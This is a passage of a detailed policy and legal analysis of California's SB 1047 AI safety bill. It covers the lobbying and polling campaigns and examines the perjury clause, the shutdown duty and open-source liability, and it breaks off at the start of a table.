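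Wiener said he could understand one of Y Combinator's objections, that a fixed number of operations might not track the risks of future models. He was blunter about the idea that companies would leave California, writing that "Miami and Austin are not a thing" as far as the forefront of technology was concerned.

Two weeks later, Fortune quoted Wiener as saying, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is." He compared the two sides to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*.

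a16z replied on August 2, in a 14-page letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. It was written in a very different style from the podcast, with dozens of footnotes citing court cases and news reports. a16z (2024) called Wiener's aim of protecting Californians "laudable" but accused him of making legal claims "inconsistent with a plain reading of the proposed bill". It repeated its objections about startups, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown requirement and open-source models.

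It also raised a new argument, that the bill violated the U.S. Constitution by burdening commerce between states. This was partly a warning to legislators that the law would face years of litigation.

Ramaswamy objected to "your characterization of us as fearmongers". Wiener had not used that word, though his phrase "scare tactic" comes close. The two sides also disagreed about what a16z had claimed. In the podcast, the interviewer said the bill would impose civil and sometimes criminal liability "on model developers", and Wiener quoted this correctly. Ramaswamy defended a different claim, that the liability would fall "on startups and their founders". This mattered because one of Wiener's main complaints was that a16z was frightening startups about a bill that did not cover them.

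Ramaswamy urged Wiener to "seriously reconsider" the perjury provision but offered no alternative wording for any part of the bill. The August amendments removed the provision, but a16z still opposed the bill. It probably would not have accepted any amended version, because Midha had said in June that there should be "zero liability at the model layer", and the bill's purpose was to make model developers responsible for safety.

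The journalist Garrison Lovely, who supported the bill, made the sharpest attack on a16z. In *Lies and deception*, he accused the firm of "outright lies" but also called its campaign extraordinarily successful because it had brought so much attention to a state bill. a16z did not respond to his request for comment. In December, after the veto, a16z partner Martin Casado said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?"

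### From the legislature to the governor

During the week of August 5, the Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, where it holds bills that would cost the state money and later decides on them together. CalChamber (2024) listed that week's new opposition: a commentary in Fortune by a well-known computer scientist, a letter from a senior member of Congress, and another from academics at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford.

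Some of the opponents' letters shared language. On August 6, NVCA (2024) warned that if the bill were "enacted in its current form, it would have a chilling effect" on AI research. A coalition of think tanks had used almost the same words in a letter to Wiener and the legislature, which the R Street Institute published. Shared phrases are common in lobbying because groups circulate drafts and talking points, but they are a reason not to count each letter as a separate judgment of the bill.

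After the committee passed the bill with amendments, the opponents' requests became simpler. In its August 23 alert to the Assembly, CalChamber asked for a no vote and said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had already written to Newsom the day before, asking him to veto the bill "should it pass".

The Chamber of Progress and seven other groups asked for a veto on August 28, the day of the Assembly vote. In the copy NetChoice (2024) published, they argued that nobody could reliably calculate the "average market price" of computing power, which would determine whether a model crossed the $100 million threshold. They also said that some of the bill's requirements went further than the European Union's AI Act. Unusually for a coalition that included free-market groups, they complained that lawmakers had reduced CalCompute, the proposed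 public computing cluster, to "a mere feasibility study" (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*).

The bill reached Newsom on September 9. NVCA (2024) sent him a veto request three days later on behalf of hundreds of venture capital firms and the companies they had invested in. Other opponents put an *Open Letter* online with a form for adding signatures. The *Open Letter* presented its veto request as a call for "higher standards" in AI safety law, whereas a16z argued that model developers should have no liability at all.

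### The polls

Both sides published polls showing that voters agreed with them. The earliest was David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned in May. Respondents were told that the proposal would make companies test "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" before releasing them. They were also told that if the tests showed a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards", and the attorney general could hold it accountable if it did not.

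Of those asked, 77 percent supported the proposal, including 73 percent of Republicans. The description fairly outlined the bill's central duties, but it included no costs or objections and didn't name SB 1047. Supporters nonetheless cited the result as 77 percent support for the bill itself.

CalChamber promoted a poll with a very different result in late August, shortly before the final votes. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a memo by the polling firm Bold Decision, reports that 28 percent of likely voters supported SB 1047 and 46 percent opposed it. Just before the question about the bill, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

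Respondents then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they did not carry out orders from "state bureaucrats". They also read that some people thought such rules could push companies out of the state. The question did not mention safety testing, catastrophic harm or the $100 million threshold, so respondents could not tell from it why anyone had proposed the bill.

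The American Prospect reported, in an article also by Lovely, that CalChamber gave the result to Politico's California newsletter without at first publishing the full poll. Denise Davis, speaking for CalChamber, told the magazine that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. The penalties could reach tens of millions of dollars, but only for developers that had spent more than $100 million on a model. The state agency was still in the bill when Bold Decision ran the survey from August 9 to 12, but amendments had removed it by the time CalChamber was promoting the result.

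Wiener called Bold Decision's question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". The question was flawed because it gave respondents only one side's case. Strictly speaking, though, the survey was not a push poll, which is a campaign call disguised as a survey and meant to spread a message rather than measure opinion. Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 people and reported their answers.

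Most of the other polls came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that advocates regulation to prevent AI catastrophes. AIPI's *New Poll* found 59 percent support in July, and 64 percent among technology workers. AIPI's *Poll*, from early August, found 65 percent support. AIPI's executive director, Daniel Colson, said the second result showed an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill without the changes Anthropic wanted. He overstated the result, since few voters can have had firm views on details such as when the attorney general could sue.

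After criticism of its earlier surveys, AIPI wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which was sympathetic to the bill, called this an "adversarial collaboration". AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of respondents were in favor and 25 percent against. Respondents had first read a plain description of the bill's safety protocols, audits, new state board and civil lawsuits. They had then read that opponents feared harm to open-source AI and a concentration of power in the industry, and that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons.

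A few days later, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80 percent of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill. One of the bill's sponsors commissioned the poll, and its national sample is weak evidence of what California voters thought.

| 2024 | Pollster and backer | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
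| May 18–22 | David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters | 77% | – |
| July | AIPI | California voters | 59% | 20% |
| August 4–5 | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% |
| August 9–12 | Bold Decision, promoted by CalChamber | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| September 13–14 | AIPI, with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |
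| Published September 18 | YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | Registered voters nationwide | 80% | – |

Among people who took a side, support was about 38 percent in the Bold Decision poll and 71 percent in the jointly worded poll. Bold Decision's "neutral" option, which 26 percent chose, therefore does not explain the gap between the two results. The surveys were only five weeks apart and had similar sample sizes, so most of the difference probably comes from what respondents read before they answered.

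Wording also changed the answers about who should regulate AI. Bold Decision asked whether AI policy was best handled at the federal or state level, and respondents preferred federal policy by 51 to 25 percent. When AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, 47 percent wanted California to lead, and 34 percent thought only the federal government should act.

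The joint poll also suggests that opinions on the bill were not very firm. At first, 68 percent of Democrats supported it. Only 50 percent sided with the supporters when a later question named people on each side, including opponents Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco Mayor London Breed and supporter Elon Musk.

The joint poll is the best of these measurements because a critic of the bill helped write it. But its opening question left out the opponents' most popular argument, that companies and jobs would leave California, and presented the supporters' case last. The poll is good evidence that Californians liked the bill when they heard a short case for each side, though it can't show how they would have responded to months of advertising about jobs.

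### Attacks on the bill's backers

Opponents also attacked the people who had helped write the bill, mainly Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks had testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2. Two weeks later, Gray Swan, a company he had cofounded, publicly launched two AI safety products.

On July 19, Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication critical of the bill, reported that this could be "a significant conflict of interest". The bill required outside audits and safety tests, and Gray Swan might profit from selling tools for them. The publication also said that the center's lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name". In May, Nathan Calvin, the arm's senior policy counsel, had described its role as technical advice and said that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Sponsors of California bills commonly help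 draft them, so the arm's involvement was less unusual than the accusation implied.

Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not plan to offer the audits the bill required. He said the auditors would check that a company had done what it claimed, much as an accounting firm does, rather than judge whether its testing was good enough. Pirate Wires answered that developers would still need testing tools to produce evidence for auditors. That was a reasonable point, and Hendrycks's reply did not address it.

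The publication also corrected the article, which had wrongly said that the new state agency would designate the auditors and had left out a step in its account of how the lobbying arm became a sponsor.

Six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said that it took no position on SB 1047 and that its business did not depend on the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose post drew on anonymous supporters of the bill, Hendrycks gave up about $20 million in equity.

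Hendrycks had a potential conflict of interest while he held the stake, because he was promoting a law that would have made safety testing compulsory. But the stake is weak evidence that he supported the bill for money. Only a handful of companies could have afforded to train a covered model, so the bill would have created only a small market for testing. Hendrycks also kept supporting the bill after giving up the shares.

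Critics also brought up the center's links to effective altruism. Pirate Wires put the center's grants from Open Philanthropy at around $10 million. These links help explain why the center worried about human extinction, but they are irrelevant to whether the bill's requirements were sensible.

### Lobbyists and spending

The opponents' best-known lobbyist was Jason Kinney, whom a16z hired to press Newsom for a veto, according to a Fast Company report cited by The American Prospect. Kinney is a partner at Axiom Advisors, one of the highest-earning lobbying firms in California. Capitol Weekly ranked him 30th on its Top 100 list and noted that some people call him a "professional friend" because he has been close to Newsom for decades.

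Kinney was already known outside Sacramento because Newsom had attended his birthday party in November 2020, in breach of the state's COVID-19 rules. The party was at the French Laundry, an expensive Napa Valley restaurant. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020) describes Kinney as both a political adviser to the governor and a lobbyist whom companies paid to influence him.

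Y Combinator also hired its first California lobbyist, who had close ties to Newsom, according to The American Prospect. These hires made sense after the bill had passed the Senate 32–1, because a veto was the opponents' most realistic hope. They show that the firms were trying to reach Newsom, but not whether the lobbyists changed his mind.

The cost of the campaign is much harder to find out. California requires organizations that employ lobbyists to report their spending every quarter and list the bills they lobbied on, but they do not have to divide the total among those bills. A company's total is a fair guide to what it spent on SB 1047 if it lobbied on no other bill, but not if it lobbied on dozens.

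CalMatters (2024) counted nearly $168 million in spending on all state lobbying from July through September 2024, a record for a single quarter. Google spent the most, at $10.7 million, almost 90 times what it had spent in the same months of 2023. Google opposed SB 1047, but this total does not show how much it spent against the bill.

About 91 percent of Google's lobbying spending went to two groups that ran advertisements against other bills, which would have made large technology platforms pay for news. Google paid the Computer and Communications Industry Association $7 million and the California Taxpayers Association $2.75 million (CalMatters, 2024).

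The remaining $950,000 or so covered all of Google's other lobbying. Its filing lists more than 30 bills, as well as lobbying of the governor's office and several state agencies. Google could therefore have reported spending at most roughly $950,000 on SB 1047, and the true figure was probably far lower. Amazon reported more than $918,000 for the same quarter and Meta nearly $366,000, but both also had a stake in the news bills.

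Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on September 13, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision. The legislature had already passed the bill, and Newsom was not among the recipients, so the donations are poor evidence that Google was trying to influence the outcome.

Wiener did not think Google had lobbied especially hard against SB 1047 in the Capitol. "It was not a tidal wave of activity," he told CalMatters. "It was much more online and on social media." As the bill's author, he was well placed to notice pressure on other legislators, but he would have seen less of what companies said privately to the governor's staff.

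## The claim that developers could go to jail

In Y Combinator's founders' letter of June 21, which Politico covered the same day, the founders wrote that SB 1047's penalty of perjury would mean developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". They called this "a standard product liability no other product in the world suffers from". The founders confused perjury, the crime of lying in a sworn statement, with product liability, which makes a company pay for harm that its product causes.

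a16z had been more careful two days earlier. Its podcast interviewer said model developers would face "civil and in some cases criminal liability", which was true as far as it went. But the interviewer didn't say what the criminal cases would be, and Midha talked about "jail time" in the same conversation, so listeners could easily have come away with Y Combinator's version. The think tanks that wrote jointly to Wiener had their own variant, a warning about "criminal and civil liability for actions beyond their control".

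### The clause behind the claim

The bill did contain a perjury clause. The California Legislature printed the relevant version on July 3, and it was still current when a16z replied to Wiener in August. A company had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it was complying with the bill's safety requirements. It had to do this within 30 days of first releasing a covered model, and then every year for as long as the model stayed in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate, which had to include:

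- the nature and size of the critical harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable", and the result of the company's own assessment;
- an assessment of the risk that the company could follow its safety and security protocol and still fail to prevent a critical harm;
- an account of how the signing officer had checked compliance, including the documents reviewed and the tests carried out;
- from 2028, the latest audit report.

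In the bill, "developer" means whoever trains the model, which in practice would be a company. So only a few senior executives at a few companies were at risk of a perjury charge. Y Combinator's phrase "AI software developers" suggests anyone who writes code.

The clause would have created some new criminal exposure. As early as April 8, the California Legislature's official summary said the bill would expand "the scope of the crime of perjury". The bill did not change the definition of perjury, but executives could have been prosecuted for lying in a new sworn document.

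The June 5 version, which was current when a16z posted its podcast, required more of these certificates. A company that claimed the limited duty exemption before training a model had to swear to its reasons. But the California Legislature's printed text also protected a company that made a "good faith error" about the exemption. The company had to report the error within 30 days of finishing training and stop running the model until it complied with the other rules.

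The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed this protection on June 20, along with the exemption it belonged to. Y Combinator published its letter the next day. The protection had never dealt with perjury directly, but without it the section on developers' duties did not expressly allow for honest mistakes. Anyone worried about them had to look at the general law of perjury.

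### What counts as perjury in California

Section 118 of California's Penal Code applies to anyone who certifies something under penalty of perjury and willfully states as true a material point they know is false. The maximum sentence is four years in prison.

California judges explain the crime to jurors with a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025). For a signed certificate, the prosecution has to prove six things:

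1. The defendant certified the information under penalty of perjury, in a situation where the law allowed this.
2. The defendant willfully stated that the information was true while knowing it was false.
3. The information was material, which roughly means that it mattered to the purpose of the document.
4. The defendant knew that the statement was under penalty of perjury.
5. The defendant intended to certify falsely.
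6. The defendant signed the certificate and delivered it to someone else, intending it to pass as true.

A defendant who believed the statement was true is not guilty, "even if the defendant's belief was mistaken". The prosecution also needs evidence beyond the word of a single witness to prove that a statement was false.

The law discussed so far plainly contradicts Y Combinator's claim, but section 125 of the Penal Code gives the critics some support. It treats an "unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" as equivalent to a knowing lie. Nobody fully knows what a frontier model can do, so an executive who swears that a model is safe is arguably swearing to something they don't know. If courts read section 125 literally, an honest forecast that turned out wrong could be perjury.

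California courts have not read the perjury law to cover honest mistakes since 1898, when the state Supreme Court decided *People v. Von Tiedeman*. Carl Von Tiedeman had testified that a photograph showed a woman he had met, who had introduced herself as Harriet Christy. The trial judge told the jury that Von Tiedeman was guilty if the photograph showed someone else, because nobody can know something that is false. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It said that a witness who swears John Smith was somewhere on Saturday night, but actually saw him there on Sunday, does not commit perjury if the mistake is honest.

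According to the court, section 125 covers people who make a flat statement "with the consciousness that" they do not know it to be true. The court also quoted with approval a legal treatise's statement that carelessness was not enough, even where "a little diligence" would have revealed the mistake. It repeated this reading a century later in a tax case, *People v. Hagen* (1998).

The critics' best authority is *People v. Bass*, a 1959 ruling by the California Court of Appeal. The judges said a witness had at the very least spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something he didn't know to be true, and that this "might well constitute perjury". But they had already agreed with the trial court that he had lied knowingly, so they didn't need the remark about recklessness to decide the case. The Supreme Court's rulings also take precedence over those of a lower court.

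Under section 125, an executive could be convicted of perjury for swearing to a statement as fact while knowing it was a guess, but not for certifying something they believed was true, even if the belief was careless.

### Three certificates

Suppose a company's tests show a model giving workable instructions for making a biological weapon. The chief technology officer reads the results and then certifies that the assessment found no serious danger. This is perjury, because the officer knows the statement is false and it concerns the sort of harm the bill was meant to prevent. The account of which documents the officer reviewed would help prove what he or she knew. If a subordinate had hidden the results, the officer would not be guilty, because he or she would have believed the certificate.

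Now suppose the tests find nothing alarming, and the officer honestly certifies that the risk is low. A year later, someone uses the model in an attack that kills hundreds of people. The officer did not commit perjury, because they believed the certificate was true, even if a more careful officer would have foreseen the attack. The attorney general might still sue the company for inadequate safeguards, but that would be a civil case, with money and court orders at stake. Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail for "failing to anticipate misuse" was therefore false in this situation.

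The hardest case is an officer who is unsure which risks to list. An officer who omits a danger that seems far-fetched has little to fear, because the certificate only had to cover harms that the model might "reasonably" cause. Omitting a danger that the officer considers serious is riskier, though California law seems to offer some protection even then. As the Daily Journal's *The whole truth* explains, the perjury statute punishes false statements, not omissions, so an answer that is literally true but incomplete cannot support a conviction.

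That rule is less comforting for someone filling in a disclosure form. A jury convicted Roger Hedgecock, a former mayor of San Diego, on 12 counts of perjury over financial disclosure forms he had signed under penalty of perjury. Among other things, he had left out a $3,000 check from a supporter. The trial judge sentenced him to three years of probation, including a year in the county jail.

In *People v. Hedgecock* (1990), the California Supreme Court reversed the perjury convictions because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether the missing information was material. But the court accepted that an omission from a required form could be material and so support a charge, probably because signing a form that asks for every contribution amounts to saying that the list is complete. Lawyers were still disputing the limits of the rule in *Cabe v. Superior Court* (1998), a California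 Court of Appeal case in which the defendant relied on literal truth and the prosecution relied on an earlier case about prospective jurors who had left out information.

An SB 1047 certificate would have been more like Hedgecock's forms than an answer in court, because the bill specified what it had to contain. An officer who knowingly left out a serious danger could therefore have faced a charge. But Hedgecock left out payments, and whether a payment was made is a factual question. The officer would have been judging whether a model might "reasonably" enable a cyberattack, and it would have been much harder to prove that the officer did not believe the judgment he or she signed.

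Section 125 could also have applied to an unsure officer. Suppose an officer knew that the company had never tested for some danger, but flatly certified that the model did not pose it. That could be perjury even if the model later turned out to be harmless, because the court in *Von Tiedeman* said that such a statement is criminal even when it happens to be true. The officer could have avoided perjury by writing that the company had not tested for the danger, though that might have been an admission that the company had broken the bill's testing rules.

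### Wiener's rebuttal and a16z's reply

Wiener dealt with the jail claim first in his July 1 letter. He wrote that perjury means an intentional lie, "whether on a driver's license application, a tax return" or another statement to the government. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he added, and neither are harms that result from a model or "incorrect predictions about a model's performance".

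Wiener summarized the law well and fully answered Y Combinator, but he oversimplified slightly by leaving out section 125, under which a person can commit perjury by swearing to something they don't know to be true.

In its August 2 letter, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) did not defend Y Combinator's sentence. It conceded that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct" but argued that the legal test was willfulness, which it defined as being willing to commit the act and knowing the facts. That definition omits the intent to certify falsely, which the standard perjury instruction requires. The California Supreme Court had said in *Hagen* that "willfully" means more in perjury cases than simply choosing to act.

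a16z's better argument was that forecasts of risk are too imprecise to swear to. Officers would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them. a16z said they could face criminal liability for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". This went too far, since an officer who honestly thought a danger too remote to mention would not have been lying.

But the certificate's central statement, that the company had complied, was imprecise. The company could comply only if its safeguards were "reasonable" and no "unreasonable risk" remained, and executives could rarely be certain of either. An officer with real doubts who signed without qualification would have come close to what section 125 describes. The Frontier Model Division, which did not yet exist, was supposed to decide the certificate's format, and therefore whether it had room for an officer to express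 those doubts.

That version of the claim is arguable, because an honest executive was very unlikely to go to prison but might reasonably have hesitated to sign. A sentence protecting statements made in good faith would have removed most of the reason to hesitate. Legislators included one in SB 53, the narrower bill that followed in 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's ban on false statements exempted those "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances."

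a16z also complained that software developers had never before had to swear to a product's risks "even before those products are made commercially available". This did not match the bill in print. Both certificates in the July 3 version were for models already in use or available for use, and the first was due up to 30 days after release. The complaint would have fitted the June 5 version better, because of the exemption that companies could claim before training.

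a16z's last argument was that lawyers would tell executives to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates too padded to be useful. As evidence, it cited a study of financial reporting, which found that analysts made worse decisions once disclosures grew past a certain length. This is the strongest part of a16z's case on perjury, because it would hold even if no prosecutor brought a charge. Listing an extra risk would do an executive no harm, while omitting one might lead to an investigation. The certificates were meant to help the state identify dangerous models, and a list of everything that could go wrong would not do that.

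### Would anyone have prosecuted?

a16z did not raise the possibility that a prosecutor might abuse the clause. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, came closer. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng pointed out that leading researchers disagree about what harms models might cause, and asked how a team was supposed to work this out and swear to it. He warned that perjury could lead to "fines and even jail time". He then imagined an "aggressive prosecutor" who, years after a release, persuades a jury that a developer's safeguards were not reasonable in hindsight.

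Ng conflated civil liability with perjury. A jury that found the safeguards unreasonable would have been deciding a civil suit. To convict an executive of perjury, a jury would have had to find that the executive knew the certificate was false when signing it, and a later change of opinion about AI could not prove that. Ng, who noted that he is not a lawyer, suggested that developers could rely on expert advice to show they had not intended to lie. That fits the law well, because an honest belief is a complete defense to perjury. But an investigation can be expensive and damaging even without a conviction, so the fear of an ambitious prosecutor had some basis.

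Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, counts the jail claim among the four most significant misrepresentations of the bill. It quotes a more extreme version, in which the Frontier Model Division could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Its main legal point, like Wiener's, is that perjury requires a knowing falsehood. It makes a small mistake in describing the safety and security protocols as the sworn documents. Under the July text, companies had to send the state a copy of the protocol, but the document they swore to was the certificate of compliance.

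Brookings adds, without giving figures, that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win a conviction, because intent is hard to prove. In its view, the penalty mostly serves to impress on people that they have to tell the truth. Prosecutors do sometimes bring cases over routine paperwork, including the kind Wiener mentioned. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Flores* (1995), the defendant had stood trial for perjury over a driver's license application. But that case, like Hedgecock's, was about information on an ordinary form, and a forecast of what an AI model might do would be a much less attractive basis for a prosecution.

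Perjury cases are rare, which weakens both the critics' argument and the argument for having the clause. If prosecutors would almost never have used it, it would have added little to the bill's other penalties. Supporters could still argue that a deliberate lie about a catastrophic danger deserves criminal punishment, and Brookings thought it might. Even so, the clause was probably more useful to opponents as a talking point than it would have been to the state for enforcement.

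### The August amendment

Wiener dropped the clause in the August 15 amendments. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by the bill's supporters, states that the bill "imposes no new criminal liability". The certificates became "statements of compliance". Fortune (2024) reported on August 26 that the penalty for lying to the government was now civil instead of criminal. Brookings described the replacement as California's standard civil liability for false statements in documents submitted to the government, and doubted that the change would make much practical difference.

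A senior executive still had to sign the statement, so lawyers would have had some reason to pad it. But once the amended text was published, it was inaccurate to say that the bill exposed developers to prison for perjury, and CalChamber accepted in its August 23 alert that Wiener had dealt with the issue.

The bill's supporters kept attacking the claim after the August amendments had removed the criminal penalty. Lovely called Y Combinator's sentence "flatly untrue" and said that a16z had misled people by not explaining that only those who intentionally lied to the government faced criminal liability. He was right about both, but he never used the word perjury or mentioned that the penalty had been removed.

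## The claim that the bill would harm open-source AI

Y Combinator wrote in June that the bill's "kill switch" and safety tests "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Opponents made claims like this for two separate reasons, which they often combined. CalChamber gave both in a sentence quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection: developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models, and they "may be held liable for downstream uses over which they have no control".

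Critics argued that no open model could comply with the shutdown requirement, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. They also argued that the original developer would be liable for harm done with versions other people had modified. The August amendments fully resolved the shutdown objection but only partly resolved the one about liability.

### The shutdown duty in the spring

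From the start, the bill required a developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown before it began training a covered model. The April 8 version defined this as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined "person" to include individuals, companies, associations and any other nongovernmental group. Read literally, this meant that a company that published a model had to be able to stop it on the laptop of anyone who had downloaded it. The company would have needed a remote switch that users could not remove, but people who have a model's parameters can run them with whatever software they like.

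In his July 1 letter to Y Combinator and a16z, Wiener wrote that he had always intended the shutdown requirement to cover only models within the developer's control. He also said he believed the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives they no longer controlled.

The critics had the stronger argument about the spring text. The bill had a separate defined term for developers and used it constantly, so the choice of "person" looks deliberate. But his reading has some merit. If "a person" meant anyone at all, the words about custody, control and possession added almost nothing, because nearly every computer is in somebody's possession. A court might have concluded that the legislature meant the developer.

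Some of the bill's defenders were more certain than Wiener. Brookings states that versions before June 20 "unambiguously" required the developer to control the model, which is not true of the April print. Lovely quoted Wiener's sentence without the words "we believe", presenting a legal opinion as fact.

Even in the spring, a developer that could rule out hazardous capabilities in a large model was exempt from the duty and could have published the model without any means of shutting it down. But the exemption test was demanding, and a company could not be sure of passing it when it decided to spend $100 million on training.

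### The two June amendments

Wiener fixed most of the problem on June 5. The California Legislature replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted any model that people received under a license "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. This is a roundabout description of an ordinary open-source license, which anyone may accept without asking permission. From then on, Wiener was right that the duty did not reach downloaded open models. CalChamber still called the exclusions "altogether insufficient" and, fairly, "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

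The privacy committee then tried to simplify the wording but brought back some of the doubt. Its June 20 version defined a full shutdown as stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". That version dropped the exemption for open licenses and applied the words about control only to derivatives.

a16z noticed. On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the duty applied to all covered models, "whether in the control of the developer or not". As a matter of grammar this was correct. Wiener had claimed a month earlier that the amendment made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, and it did not.

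a16z's reading had a problem of its own, however. The same print listed "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as one kind of derivative, and an unmodified copy is exactly what someone gets by downloading an open model. If downloads were derivatives, the developer only had to be able to stop the ones it controlled, and "a covered model" meant the original on the developer's own machines. On a16z's reading, the bill excused a developer from stopping a downloaded copy in one line and required it to stop the same copy in another.

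The committee had also explained the amendment in its analysis, which states that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control", and that the open-source community could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Elsewhere in its letter, a16z pointed out that courts turn to legislative history when a law's wording is ambiguous. That history includes a committee's analysis of its own amendment, and this one supported Wiener.

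Between June 20 and August 19, therefore, Wiener was probably right about how a court would have applied the bill, and a16z was right that the text did not plainly limit the duty. Brookings reached a similar view when it considered a Fortune article in which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had made the shutdown argument. It called the question of whether Li had misrepresented the bill "more ambiguous" than the other claims it examined, because the bill did not qualify "a covered model." A short note by the European Audiovisual Observatory, which had no part in the dispute, also lists "a covered model" without mentioning control.

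a16z had two further objections to the shutdown duty, both weaker. It argued that every model would need a kill switch, because a developer could not know before training whether its model would be covered. But a company planning a $5 million training run would have known that it was nowhere near the threshold.

It also warned that hackers could exploit kill switches, much as they exploit back doors in encryption. This would have been a serious worry if the switch had to be inside the model. According to the committee, however, its amendment let developers put the capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model. A company could then shut down its own servers without giving hackers a way into anyone else's copy of the model.

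### What changed in August

In the August 19 version of the bill, the words "controlled by a developer" applied to covered models as well as to derivatives. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide by the bill's supporters, explains that a developer that has released a model's parameters therefore has no duty to shut down the copies other people use. From that date, the argument that the bill would require developers to shut down those copies was false.

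Opponents kept making the claim anyway. On the same day, Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted the AI Alliance's open letter, which argued that developers lose control of an open model once a third party downloads it. That is true, but the alliance was describing an old version of the bill. It objected that the shutdown rule covered models with "similar performance (as determined by undefined benchmarks)", a test Wiener had removed on June 5.

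The final text kept one ambiguous requirement, that a developer's cybersecurity protect against unsafe modification of "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". The phrase "controlled by the developer" may apply to both or only to derivatives, the same ambiguity that a16z had found in the shutdown rule. If it applied only to derivatives, a developer would have had to guard against changes to a model it had already given away. But the bill required only "reasonable" protections, so a court would probably not have required developers to prevent changes they had no way to stop.

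### When responsibility passed to the fine-tuner

The argument about liability started from a real flaw in the bill. In the spring versions, a modified copy of a model remained a "derivative model" no matter how much work someone else had put into it. Brookings, which defends the bill on most points, lists this among the bill's "real problems", because one company could alter another's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it.

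The June amendments moved responsibility to anyone who did enough fine-tuning. The threshold was initially a fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, so a developer that released a model for others to fine-tune also had to give them enough information to tell whether they had reached it. Two weeks later, a fixed threshold replaced the fraction and made that disclosure unnecessary.

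Under the final bill, someone who fine-tuned an open model became responsible for it only if the fine-tuning exceeded both thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million in cost. Supporters sometimes mentioned only the cost. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the House Democrats who opposed the bill, Sunny Gandhi wrote that responsibility passed to anyone who significantly fine-tuned an open model at a cost of more than $10 million. Gandhi was vice president of political affairs at Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors.

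For fine-tuning, the operations threshold was usually harder to meet than the dollar threshold. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, the point at which the bill's two main thresholds coincide, then 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million. A firm that spent $11 million on fine-tuning at that price would have passed the $10 million threshold but remained far below the operations threshold.

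a16z made the opposite mistake. It told Wiener that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law, including startups that relied on open models. The bill did count lightly modified copies as derivatives, but it put the duties concerning them on the original developer. CalChamber's complaint was that the original developer had too much responsibility for other people's changes, and on this point CalChamber had read the bill correctly.

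### An example with two modified versions

Suppose a company trains a covered model for just over $100 million, using just over 10^26 operations, and publishes it. One firm spends $4 million on computing power to fine-tune a copy, and another spends $12 million. Criminals later use each version in a separate attack on a power grid. Each version provides precise instructions that the attackers needed, and each attack causes more than $500 million of damage.

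Who had the bill's duties for each version depends partly on the price of computing power when the fine-tuning began.

| Price of computing power | $4 million version | $12 million version |
|---|---|---|
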